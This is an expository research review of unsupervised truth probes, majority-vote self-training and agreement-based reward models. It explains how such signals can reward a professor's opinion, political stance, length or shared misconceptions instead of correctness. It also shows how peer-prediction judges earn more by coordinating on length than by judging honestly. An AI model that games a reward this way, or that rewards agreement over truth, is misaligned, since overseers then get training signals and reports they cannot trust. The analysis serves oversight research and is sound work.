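In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had only been pretrained on text. Besides CCS and PCA, they tested methods that prompt the model for an answer. One of these, bootstrapping, labels examples, puts those labels into a new prompt and repeats. They also tested a probe trained on easy labelled statements comparing numbers, hoping it would carry over to harder questions.

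Their first tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained a correct and an incorrect solution, and the task was to identify the correct one. The researchers then changed each prompt in one of three ways, choosing the affected solution at random:

| Added feature | Change to the prompt | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A professor's answer agrees with one solution | More than 10 percentage points |
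| Punctuation | One solution has extra or altered punctuation | Less than 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues think the professor's answer did the most damage because it was the most salient to the model. This fits the earlier experiments, but the order of salience is a hypothesis they drew largely from the losses themselves. A separate measurement, such as the variance along each feature's direction, would test it better. The features also differ in another way, because a professor's answer is usually good evidence about a mathematics problem and punctuation is not. A model could reasonably give the professor's answer weight, since nothing in the prompt indicated that the experimenters had made it uninformative.

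The second set of tests avoids that problem because the competing features were already in the text. LIAR contains political statements labeled for factual correctness and political stance, and the two labels are uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, every method except combinations of many PCA directions still matched stance better.

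Part of this failure could be due to missing information. A small language model with no access to other sources may be unable to determine whether a politician's claim about a budget is correct, but it can often identify the claim's political leaning. The result would then show that an unsupervised probe finds another feature when the model lacks the answer. That is still a serious problem for a user who treats the probe's output as a judgment of truth.

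Missing knowledge is a less likely explanation for the results on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. The methods judged claims such as "This comment is sexually explicit," and all of them except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely. They did well when the prompt asked about toxicity instead. The prompt therefore influenced the probe less than the researchers intended, even though it named the feature they wanted.

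In a forum summary of their work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues also report that unsupervised methods did poorly at separating safe from malicious sequences of computer commands, even with equal numbers of each. They attribute this partly to salient features that nobody had deliberately inserted, such as answer length.

### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to get probes to track truth instead of the competing feature. One was ensembling, which combines the scores of many probes in the hope that some of them track truth. They used 128 or 256 directions, either random or from PCA. The unsupervised version adds the probes one at a time. It keeps a probe's answers if they agree with the current combination on more than half of the examples, and reverses them otherwise.

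This procedure prevents probes with opposite signs from cancelling out, but it does not favour truth. If most of the strong directions partly track political stance, combining them will reinforce political stance. In practice, combining PCA directions avoided political stance on LIAR but did not avoid toxicity on Civil Comments. Without labels, a researcher would not know which case applied.

The researchers also tried giving every probe in the combination the same variance, so that the most salient directions would not dominate. This lowered accuracy on GSM8K with the professor's answer, possibly because equal scaling also gives more influence to weak directions that contain mostly noise.

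The other approach used labels from the easy number comparisons. One version trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and a supervised loss on the easy one. Another used the easy labels to weight the probes in an ensemble according to how often each ranked a true comparison above a false one. A probe that did so 90% of the time received about 55 times the weight of one that did so 50% of the time.

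These labels add information about truth that the CCS loss lacks. They should penalize a probe that tracks only punctuation or politics, since such a probe cannot rank number comparisons. But they cannot penalize a probe that tracks truth on number comparisons and a professor's opinion elsewhere, because the easy examples contain no professor. In the experiments, the combined methods sometimes did better than the others, but none did so reliably across the datasets.

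### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the rival feature before training the probe. Their method, Cluster-Norm, has four steps:

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair.
2. Group similar averages into clusters, using an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, normalise the "yes" halves and the "no" halves separately.
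4. Train CCS or PCA on the result.

This can work in the random-word example because averaging the halves removes the difference between "yes" and "no" but keeps the word, so the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed". In the "Banana" cluster, the combined feature is +1 for every "yes" half and −1 for every "no" half, so subtracting the average of each set of halves makes it zero throughout. Truth remains as long as each cluster contains both questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no".

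The method helped considerably on film reviews with Mistral-7B:

| Addition to the prompt | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Probe trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Results on five other models were generally similar, although Cluster-Norm made probes on Phi-2 worse in the experiment with Alice's opinion. Cluster-Norm barely changed the effect of prompt wording on CommonClaim. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

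The method also depends on which features form the clusters. Both halves of a contrast pair contain the same question, so the model may have computed the correct answer before it reaches "yes" or "no". If that information is salient, the clusters could separate questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no". Every "yes" half in the first cluster would be true, so subtracting the average of those halves would remove information about truth along with the word "yes". Laurito and colleagues explicitly assume that the averages contain no information about truth. They think this holds in practice but say it may need further study.

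Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm on GSM8K with the professor's answer and found no appreciable improvement for CCS or PCA. They did not investigate why. One possible reason is that clusters are easier to find for Alice's opinion, which is always one of two words, than for the professor's answer, which is a different number for each problem. To group the prompts correctly, the algorithm would need a salient feature that represents which of the two solutions matches the professor's number.

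This small test used one model and one added feature, and Canavan and colleagues did not run it on LIAR or Civil Comments, so it does not show that clustering fails in general. But it shows that success with two repeated words or a one-word opinion is not enough evidence that the method will remove a less obvious competing feature.

### The limits of inserted distractions

Researchers deliberately added most of the competing features in these experiments, so the cause of a failure is easy to identify, but the results don't measure how often similar features occur in ordinary data. A random word at the end of every prompt is unusually clean and easy to encode. The results on COPA, LIAR and Civil Comments are more relevant to ordinary text, but researchers chose LIAR and Civil Comments partly because they expected competing features there.

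Inserted distractions are also easier to detect than many natural ones. The experimenters made Alice's opinion independent of the correct answer, so a probe that followed her opinion scored 50% on a balanced dataset. But a probe that followed the opinion of an expert who was right 90% of the time would score 90%, and a researcher could easily mistake it for an imperfect truth probe.

The tests cover only a few of the models that people might want to probe. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, was the largest model in the experiments on salient features, and most of the others had between 7 and 11 billion. Distracting features had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL than on T5-11B, while the one in the company experiment affected results for Chinchilla but not Mistral-7B. These results show no clear trend that could predict how a larger model, or one with more training, would behave.

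None of these experiments separates truth from the predicted human answer. For film reviews, the gold label is a human judgment of the review. For questions of fact, the experiments used questions whose answers people already knew, so a probe that tracked predicted human answers could score as well as one that tracked truth.

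## When does a self-consistency reward reinforce a shared mistake?

Unlike a probe, a majority-vote reward changes the language model, and it can make the model more likely to repeat a mistake. Wrong votes do much more harm when they push the model's parameters in the same direction. On mathematics problems they mostly push in unrelated directions and cancel out, but they would plausibly add up on questions that involve common misconceptions.

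### From samples to an update

*Self-rewarded training*, as *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes it, repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of questions and sample several answers to each from the current model.
2. Find the most frequent final answer to each question.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sampled answer that matches it, and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the parameters to make rewarded answers more likely, then start again with the updated model.

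*TTRL* (2025) uses the same reward on the unlabelled questions of a test, which is why its full name is test-time reinforcement learning.

A common method for the last step, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the average reward for that question. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, and that of ten samples, four give 12, three give 15 and the other three each give a different answer. The "majority" answer, meaning only the most frequent one, is 12, and the average reward is 0.4.

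| Sampled answer | Samples | Majority-vote reward | Reward minus average | Reward from a gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 4 | 1 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 15 (right) | 3 | 0 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Three others (wrong) | 3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

On its own, this question pushes the model towards 12 and away from 15. Only three of the ten rewards match those from a gold label. More scattered answers would have produced fewer wrong rewards. If 12 had appeared twice, 15 once and seven other answers once each, the most common answer would still be wrong, but seven of the ten rewards would be right.

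A model can receive mostly correct rewards even when most of its majority-vote answers are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect rewards, gives an example from TTRL. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

Training can also keep rewarding wrong answers even when most rewards are correct. *TRUER* (2026) audited the training of a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that about 94% of the rewards were correct at both the start and the end. In the final stage, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers.

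Sampling more answers helps only when the model's most probable answer is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors that occur because the most probable answer is wrong from errors due to sampling luck, which more samples reduce. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A majority vote is then wrong 65% of the time with 3 samples, 79% with 15 and about 98% with 101. Without outside information, a researcher generally cannot detect the error, because a wrong answer can win by a large margin.

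Wrong majorities are common on hard problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), which proposes checking votes with a tool, found them on 26% of questions in MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, and on 73% of the harder problems from the AIME 2024 competition.

### Collapse and varied wrong answers

Rewards that a model computes from its own outputs can lead to degenerate solutions. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five such rewards on the open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses very short, because every extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low uncertainty about each token produced repetitive text. Majority voting was among the slowest to deteriorate.

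Training with majority voting can still lead to the same answer for every question. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model in which some parameters each affect a single question and one shared parameter, such as a general preference for a particular number, affects them all. With N questions, each question's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives the signal from every question.

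While many answers are still uncertain, a small accidental shift towards one answer wins that answer more votes, which enlarge the shift. With few questions, the model becomes confident in separate answers before the shift has grown much, but with many, the shift has longer to grow. In one set of Ding's simulations, the threshold between these outcomes was about 536 questions. He and colleagues had found a similar pattern in real training. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but in runs on 512 or more, the reward rose as its accuracy fell.

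Ding also tried an anti-collapse remedy on a small network that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The remedy, a bonus for keeping the two possible answers balanced across a batch, stopped the network from giving the same answer to every input. The network's answers became confident and balanced, but they followed a pattern in its own features that was unrelated to the task, and accuracy fell to chance.

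In this experiment, training produced the kind of solution that Farquhar and colleagues had proved possible for CCS. The network was tiny and had only two answers to choose from, so the result does not show how often this would happen in a language model. A language model can also fail while giving a different answer to each question, if training makes it more confident in the answers it already tended to give.

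### How the favoured answer takes over

He and colleagues derive this effect for a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives the current majority answer. In each round, training maximises the average reward minus b times the KL divergence from the model at the start of the round.

The best possible result has a known form. Multiply the probability of each response by e^(reward/b), then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their total becomes p e^(1/b). The others have a reward of 0, so their total stays at 1 − p. Rescaling gives the new probability of the majority answer:

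p′ = p e^(1/b) / (p e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

The formula does not depend on whether the answer is true. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 35%, with b = 1 and full optimisation in each round. After the first round, the wrong answer's probability is (0.40 × 2.718)/(0.40 × 2.718 + 0.60) = 0.64.

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
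| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A lead of five percentage points is enough for the wrong answer to become dominant. If the right answer had started at 40% instead, the same calculation would show an improvement in accuracy.

He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1, provided the majority never changes and every update makes it more likely. They call this sharpening. Real training takes one gradient step per round, so it moves only part of the way towards p′. In the limit, the model answers each question with its initial majority answer. If those answers differ from question to question, the solution is non-degenerate, and it may be right on some questions and wrong on others.

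The calculation lets the reference model change every round. If the reference model stayed frozen at its starting point, the penalty would hold the wrong answer at 64% (p′ = 0.64) in every round, but it would leave the right answer at 21%. When He and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and several other settings, performance eventually declined in nearly all cases.

The researchers also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, for 100 passes per problem. They rewarded confidence in the whole response instead of agreement, but their analysis of sharpening covers both. They then checked the model's greedy response, which takes the most probable token at every step. Training changed whether this response was correct on only 3 problems, two of which went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, it strengthened the initial preference.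 On the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's initial greedy response was wrong.

The theorem's assumption that the majority never changes is least plausible when two answers start close together. In the example above, suppose the remaining 25% is spread thinly over many answers. In a vote among three samples, the wrong answer then gets at least two votes 35% of the time and the right answer does 28% of the time, so a few chance wins could put the right answer ahead.

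Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied such close races in *The Race Is Decided Early!* by training three models on multiple-choice questions with ten options. When two answers started nearly level, chance in the first few rounds largely determined which won, and the reward then widened the lead. They continued training on some sets of questions after an answer had reached 95%, and the models did not later switch to another answer on any of the 1,792 questions that had reached this point.

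Before training, Hwang and colleagues could forecast which answers would win more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the results. Early luck can help as well as harm. For one model, 113 of the 500 questions started with a wrong answer ranked first and the right answer second. The answers were single letters, so it is unclear how well the forecasts would work for long written solutions.

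### Why wrong votes can cancel

TTRL raised the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500. This accuracy could not have risen if training only made the model more likely to give its initial majority answer to each question. Training on some questions must therefore change the answers to others.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation and the strongest evidence against a simple sharpening account. Each question in a batch contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the parameters, and training adds these gradients into a single update. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

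The rest of the batch can therefore correct a wrong vote. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 of the analyzed questions had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

This works because unrelated errors add up slowly. Suppose 100 wrong votes each add a sideways push of length 1 to the update. The total push has a length of about √100 = 10 if their directions are unrelated, and 100 if their directions are the same. With four times as many questions, these totals grow to about 20 and 400, while the useful part of the update, which many questions share, becomes about four times as long. Relative to that useful part, unrelated errors halve and shared errors stay the same.

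Wilson and colleagues compare the majority-vote update with the gold update, which is the update the same sampled answers would produce with gold labels. They split the difference into two parts:

- **Shrinkage** is the fraction of the gold update that the majority-vote update fails to deliver.
- **Misdirection** is the length of the sideways part, divided by the length of the gold update.

Together these determine the cosine of the angle between the two updates:

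cosine = (1 − shrinkage) / √[(1 − shrinkage)² + misdirection²]

For example, if the gold update is (10, 0) and the majority-vote update is (8, 6), shrinkage is 0.2, misdirection is 0.6 and the cosine is 0.8. A cosine of 1 means the updates point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they are opposite. Shrinkage alone acts much like a lower learning rate, so only misdirection changes the direction of training.

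Even two gold updates point in somewhat different directions if they come from different questions. Wilson and colleagues correct for this by splitting the questions into two halves and measuring three cosines between updates from different halves: X for majority vote against gold, Y for gold against gold, and Z for majority vote against majority vote. The corrected cosine is X/√(YZ), which for Qwen3-1.7B-Base is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831) = 0.997.

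The corrected cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models. Values above 1 come from sampling error, which was as much as ±0.08 for the Llama models. Majority votes and gold labels therefore pushed these models in nearly the same average direction at the start of training.

### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

To separate the number of errors from their pattern, Wilson and colleagues corrupted gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. In one version they flipped rewards at random. In the other they flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, so the errors favored short responses on every question.

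| Rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Flipping labels at random 20% of the time gives correct responses an average reward of 0.8 and incorrect ones 0.2. The gap falls from 1 to 0.6, so the expected update is 60% as long but points the same way. When the errors follow the length rule instead, the same error rate turns the expected update about 73 degrees away from the one gold labels would give. At a 31% error rate, the angle exceeds 90 degrees, so training would on average move slightly away from what the gold labels favour.

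Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these responses. The errors were about as unrelated across questions as those from a purely random reward.

The error rate becomes unimportant only when the errors are unrelated, so Wilson and colleagues go too far in concluding that the structure of the errors matters and their rate does not. The rate clearly matters in the right-hand column of the table. Under their own formula, misdirection from shared errors in a large batch is also proportional to the share of questions with wrong votes.

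Full training runs give similar but less clear-cut results. Gupta and Joshi report that randomly flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from about 76% to 72%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Another experiment replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that a model had produced itself. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the labels were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Training on a model's own mistakes therefore does some lasting damage, even in mathematics.

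### Improvement on unseen problems

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions using either majority votes or gold labels. They tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, nearly all of which were absent from the training data. Before training, the majority answer among 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was correct on 13 of those 66.

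The share that changed from wrong to right was 20%, compared with about 7% when the researchers compared two sets of samples from the same trained model. Of the 68 problems with a correct majority at the start, 3 ended with a wrong one. Since the model had not trained on these problems, the improvement must have come from training on others.

He and colleagues also found that training a model on its mistakes can improve its answers to other problems. When they trained on 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, its accuracy on two sets of competition problems still rose. In a smaller test, training on any one of six problems with mostly wrong rewards corrected the model's answers to two other problems. But those two had also improved when the researchers trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to correct.

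Such gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because Qwen models can improve even when the rewards contain no information about correctness. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for gold rewards. Researchers disagree about why, and one suggestion is that the model had seen the test problems in earlier training. Wilson and colleagues measured gradients on both Qwen and Llama models but ran full training only on Qwen.

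Training on gold labels also improved accuracy more than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples on all of MATH-500 rose from 0.747 to 0.845 with gold labels and to 0.772 with majority votes.

| Gain on MATH-500 | Majority-vote training | Gold training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of a vote among 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

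Majority-vote training achieved about 90% of the gain from gold-label training on single answers, but only about a quarter of the gain on majority votes. We would expect this if the model mostly learned to give its most common answer more often, which is called sharpening. The corrections on unseen problems show that it also learned something else, though much less than it did from gold labels.

Doubling the number of questions per batch did not close the gap in a test after ten steps, so sideways errors that failed to cancel within a batch are unlikely to explain it. Errors may instead add up from one update to the next. Over nine successive steps, Wilson and colleagues found that the errors had a slight common direction and accumulated somewhat faster than unrelated errors would.

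They stopped training after 26 steps, so their results are weak evidence about what happens later. He et al. found that majority voting matched training on gold labels early on but eventually fell behind, and that training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with their most stable settings. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that prolonged training on majority votes remained stable only when a model specialised in mathematics was trained on mathematics. When a general model was trained on science questions, the reward rose sharply and performance then declined.

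Average accuracy can also hide losses on particular problems. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models lost 21.6% of problems and learned 0.7%, although their accuracy on single answers stayed flat or rose.

Freezing the source of the labels, one of the remedies for collapse, can slow useful learning without making the labels more accurate. Wilson and colleagues took the model after 20 steps and compared its votes with those of the original model. The majority vote was correct on 35% of questions for the current model and 33% for the original. However, the current model's votes delivered 98% of the gold update, while the original model's votes delivered only 63% and caused more misdirection.

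### When mistakes share a direction

The two accounts are compatible because their updates used different numbers of questions. In He and colleagues' 25-problem study, each update used a single question, so no other question could counteract a wrong reward. Wilson and colleagues used 256 varied questions per step. If training repeats the same questions many times, even a small contribution from each question's wrong vote may accumulate.

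A competing latent variable matters when it predicts a model's errors on different questions. For example, what most people would say predicts the popular wrong answers about whether bats are blind, how long a goldfish remembers things and whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Rewarding those answers could make the model more likely to give the popular answer to other questions too. In mathematics, by contrast, a model might drop a minus sign in one problem and misread a condition in another, and rewarding both mistakes does not strengthen any single tendency.

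The answers would still vary with the question, so this would not look like collapse, and the remedies for collapse might not prevent it.

Wilson and colleagues' cosine could also fail to reveal the problem. Suppose wrong votes on 10% of the questions produce sideways errors that are as large as the gold gradients and as well aligned with one another. Their formula then gives a misdirection of about 0.1 in a large batch and, without shrinkage, a cosine of 0.995. The update would point almost exactly in the gold direction but still contain a consistent push towards the misconception. The other 90% of questions might outweigh that push or have no effect on it, and a single cosine for the whole batch doesn't show which.

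Wilson and colleagues predict that majority-vote training should fail where many questions tend to elicit a widely held misconception. They did not test this on misconceptions, and as of early December 2026 no later study seems to have done so. Their experiment with response length shows how a shared error can affect an update, but they imposed that error themselves.

The existing evidence on factual questions is indirect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Different models therefore often make the same mistake on a question, but we would need to measure gradients to learn whether one model's mistakes on many questions push its parameters in the same direction.

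Researchers could test this directly by comparing how closely update errors align on mathematics problems and on questions that invite misconceptions, then training on both and checking the model's answers to new questions. They would need gold labels, because the error in an update is its difference from the update that gold labels would give. They could therefore run the test on misconceptions that people have already corrected, but not on mistakes that people still share with the model.

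## What does a reward model trained on agreement learn to reward?

A reward model is a language model that scores responses, and developers use its scores to train another model. A reward model can reward a clear explanation or a helpful letter, which majority voting cannot do because it only works when a program can compare short final answers. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one.

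Researchers have tried two ways of using agreement in place of human judgments. One is to search for a set of preferences that are consistent with one another and train the reward model on them. The other is to have several models judge each response and to reward each judge for agreeing with the others. Both methods favour any variable that makes the labels or judgments easy to predict from one another, which could be the quality of the response but could also be its length.

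### Searching for preferences that fit together

Wen and colleagues call their search for mutually predictable labels internal coherence maximisation (ICM). To label preferences, ICM turns each pair of responses into a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and labels it true or false. It gives a whole set of labels the score

U = α × [sum of log P(label | its claim and all the other labelled claims)] − number of contradictions

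The sum in brackets is the mutual predictability. For each claim, the program puts all the other claims and their labels into the prompt and records the probability that a pretrained model gives to that claim's label. A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks a logical rule, here that two responses cannot each be better than the other. The constant α, between 20 and 50 in the experiments, balances mutual predictability against contradictions.

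A thousand claims have too many possible labellings to check, so the search is approximate:

1. Give eight random claims random labels and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the best.
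4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search continues.

With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. The search can therefore undo poor early choices. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

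ICM can also distinguish a set of labels from the same set with every label flipped, which CCS cannot do. For example, the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" can both be labeled true or both be labeled false with equal consistency. A pretrained model assigns a higher probability to both being true because it has learned how people use the word "harmless".

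### Ranking by length obeys the same rule

Five responses form ten pairs. If each pair has one winner, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose the winners, and all of them obey the rule. Of these, 5! = 120 are strict rankings, and the rest contain a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Adding a rule against cycles would leave all 120 rankings, including these two:

| Response | Words | Factual errors | Place by accuracy | Place by length |
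|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 150 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 210 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 300 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The two rankings disagree on nine of the ten pairs, but neither contains a contradiction. The choice between them depends on mutual predictability, which may be higher for length. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.95 when the other labels follow length and 0.80 when they follow accuracy. The log probabilities then sum to −5.1 for length and −22.3 for accuracy, so ICM would select the ranking by length.

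The wording of the claim helps prevent this, since people do not use "helpful" to mean "long". But if a model learned from texts in which people tend to praise long answers, it will tend to treat longer answers as more helpful. A developer could remove the problem by comparing only responses of equal length, which makes length useless for predicting the labels. As with the background in a video, this requires knowing in advance which feature is irrelevant.

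The pretrained model's existing standard of quality also limits the search, which may explain why ICM failed to find the labels that favoured poems about the sun. Those labels may well have had a high score, since a model shown many poems labelled this way could probably pick up the rule. But the search started from eight random labels and kept proposing the labels to which the model already gave the highest probability, so it had little chance of reaching the intended ones. A developer with an unusual preference would therefore get a reward model that follows the pretrained model's standard instead.

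### How good were the reward models?

On standard tasks, ICM did about as well as training on labels that people had supplied, and much better than CCS:

| Task | ICM | Labels from people | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is the solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA: is the answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) | 63.0% |
| Alpaca: which response is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one annotator per pair) | 53.0% |

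Alpaca is the closest of the three to reward modelling, but it doesn't have gold labels in the way mathematics problems do. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of four annotators. The 68% therefore measures how well ICM predicts what most annotators prefer, and a model that had learned a bias common among annotators would get credit for it.

The rule about contradictions mattered most on Alpaca. Without it, ICM almost always gave every claim the same label, which seldom happened on TruthfulQA. The rule prevented this collapse, and the pretrained model's predictions otherwise determined the labels.

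Wen and colleagues then trained reward models for a chat assistant. They used a faster version of ICM that divides the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all but one, and relabels the one left out. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the preferred response is known. A reward model built from Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 unlabelled pairs scored 0.79 on average, and one built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.69.

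When trained on 5,000 high-quality human labels instead of ICM labels, the Haiku model did slightly worse and the Sonnet model did better. Much of the Sonnet model's improvement came from two difficult test sets, one of conversations and one of mathematics. Most reward models scored close to chance on these, but the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 0.66. On such questions, the human labels provided information that the ICM labels lacked.

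The researchers used each Sonnet reward model to train an assistant. The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding, and it learned chat about 2.5 times as fast. But another reward model, built from Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants. If all three reward models favoured confident or lengthy answers, the bias would not be visible in the scores.

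Patterned errors may not always be worse than random ones. In one control experiment, Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with gold labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, and ICM's labels produced better results. They suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task. Patterned errors may do little harm when that understanding is close to the intended one, as it probably was here.

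### Which ingredients of ICM matter?

In a 2026 replication, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked whether ICM needs mutual predictability. They built simpler methods from ICM's other parts: showing the model a few labelled examples, enforcing the logical rules, feeding the model's predictions back into the prompt as new examples, and keeping only the most confident predictions. On several tasks, these methods performed nearly as well as training on the same small number of gold labels.

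On Alpaca, a prompt containing one example with a random label scored less than one percentage point below a prompt with several gold labels. The model seems to have learned from the example what kind of answer to give, since the label contained no information about quality. The content of the labels did matter on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but rose to about 68% with gold ones.

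Logical rules also had a strong effect. Fine-tuning on the model's own first predictions, after correcting them for consistency, nearly matched fine-tuning on gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the rule also contained information about the answers. The dataset gives several responses to each question, and the consistency check used the gold labels to decide which responses had to share a label. If a model confidently labeled one response false, the check could then label several others correctly. Some of ICM's success on TruthfulQA may come from this leak.

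Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code, and other researchers told them of similar problems. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require gold labels, which someone who needs an unsupervised method doesn't have.

When the training sets grew more than tenfold, accuracy rose about 10 points with gold labels, while most of the simple label-free methods stayed level or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself at this scale. They stress that their datasets were roughly balanced and had no common feature more salient than the correct answer, and they see no strong reason to expect success where a consistent and salient human belief is wrong. In later stress tests, Canavan and colleagues added features more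 salient than the correct answer, and accuracy fell.

### Paying judges to agree

The second design, peer prediction, comes from economics. It is a family of payment rules for collecting honest reports when nobody can check them, such as the grades students give one another's essays. Each person's payment depends on how their reports relate to those of their peers.

Paying for agreement alone invites everyone to give the same report every time. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, by Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), analyses a remedy that earlier researchers had devised for yes–no reports. It pays two judges for agreeing about the same item and subtracts how often their reports match on *different* items:

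payment = P(same report on one item) − P(same report on two different items)

Two judges who always report "good" agree every time, so the rewarded and subtracted agreement rates are both 1 and their reward is 1 − 1 = 0. The subtraction therefore counters collapse by giving constant reports no reward.

Now consider two judges of responses, half of which are correct. Each judge recognises whether a response is correct 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which is 68% of the time. Two other judges ignore correctness and call the longer half of the responses "good". If length is unrelated to correctness, the payments are:

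| What the two judges follow | Agreement | Chance agreement | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always report "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One follows correctness, the other length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both follow correctness, 80% accurate | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both follow length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The judges who follow length score almost three times as high as the honest ones. Greater accuracy narrows the gap, but closes it only if the honest judges make no errors. Honest judges with accuracy a score 2(a − 0.5)², which is 0.41 at 95% accuracy and 0.50 at 100%.

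The second row shows that both patterns are stable. Whether the judges both follow correctness or both follow length, a judge who switches alone loses. Economists call such a pattern an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing alone.

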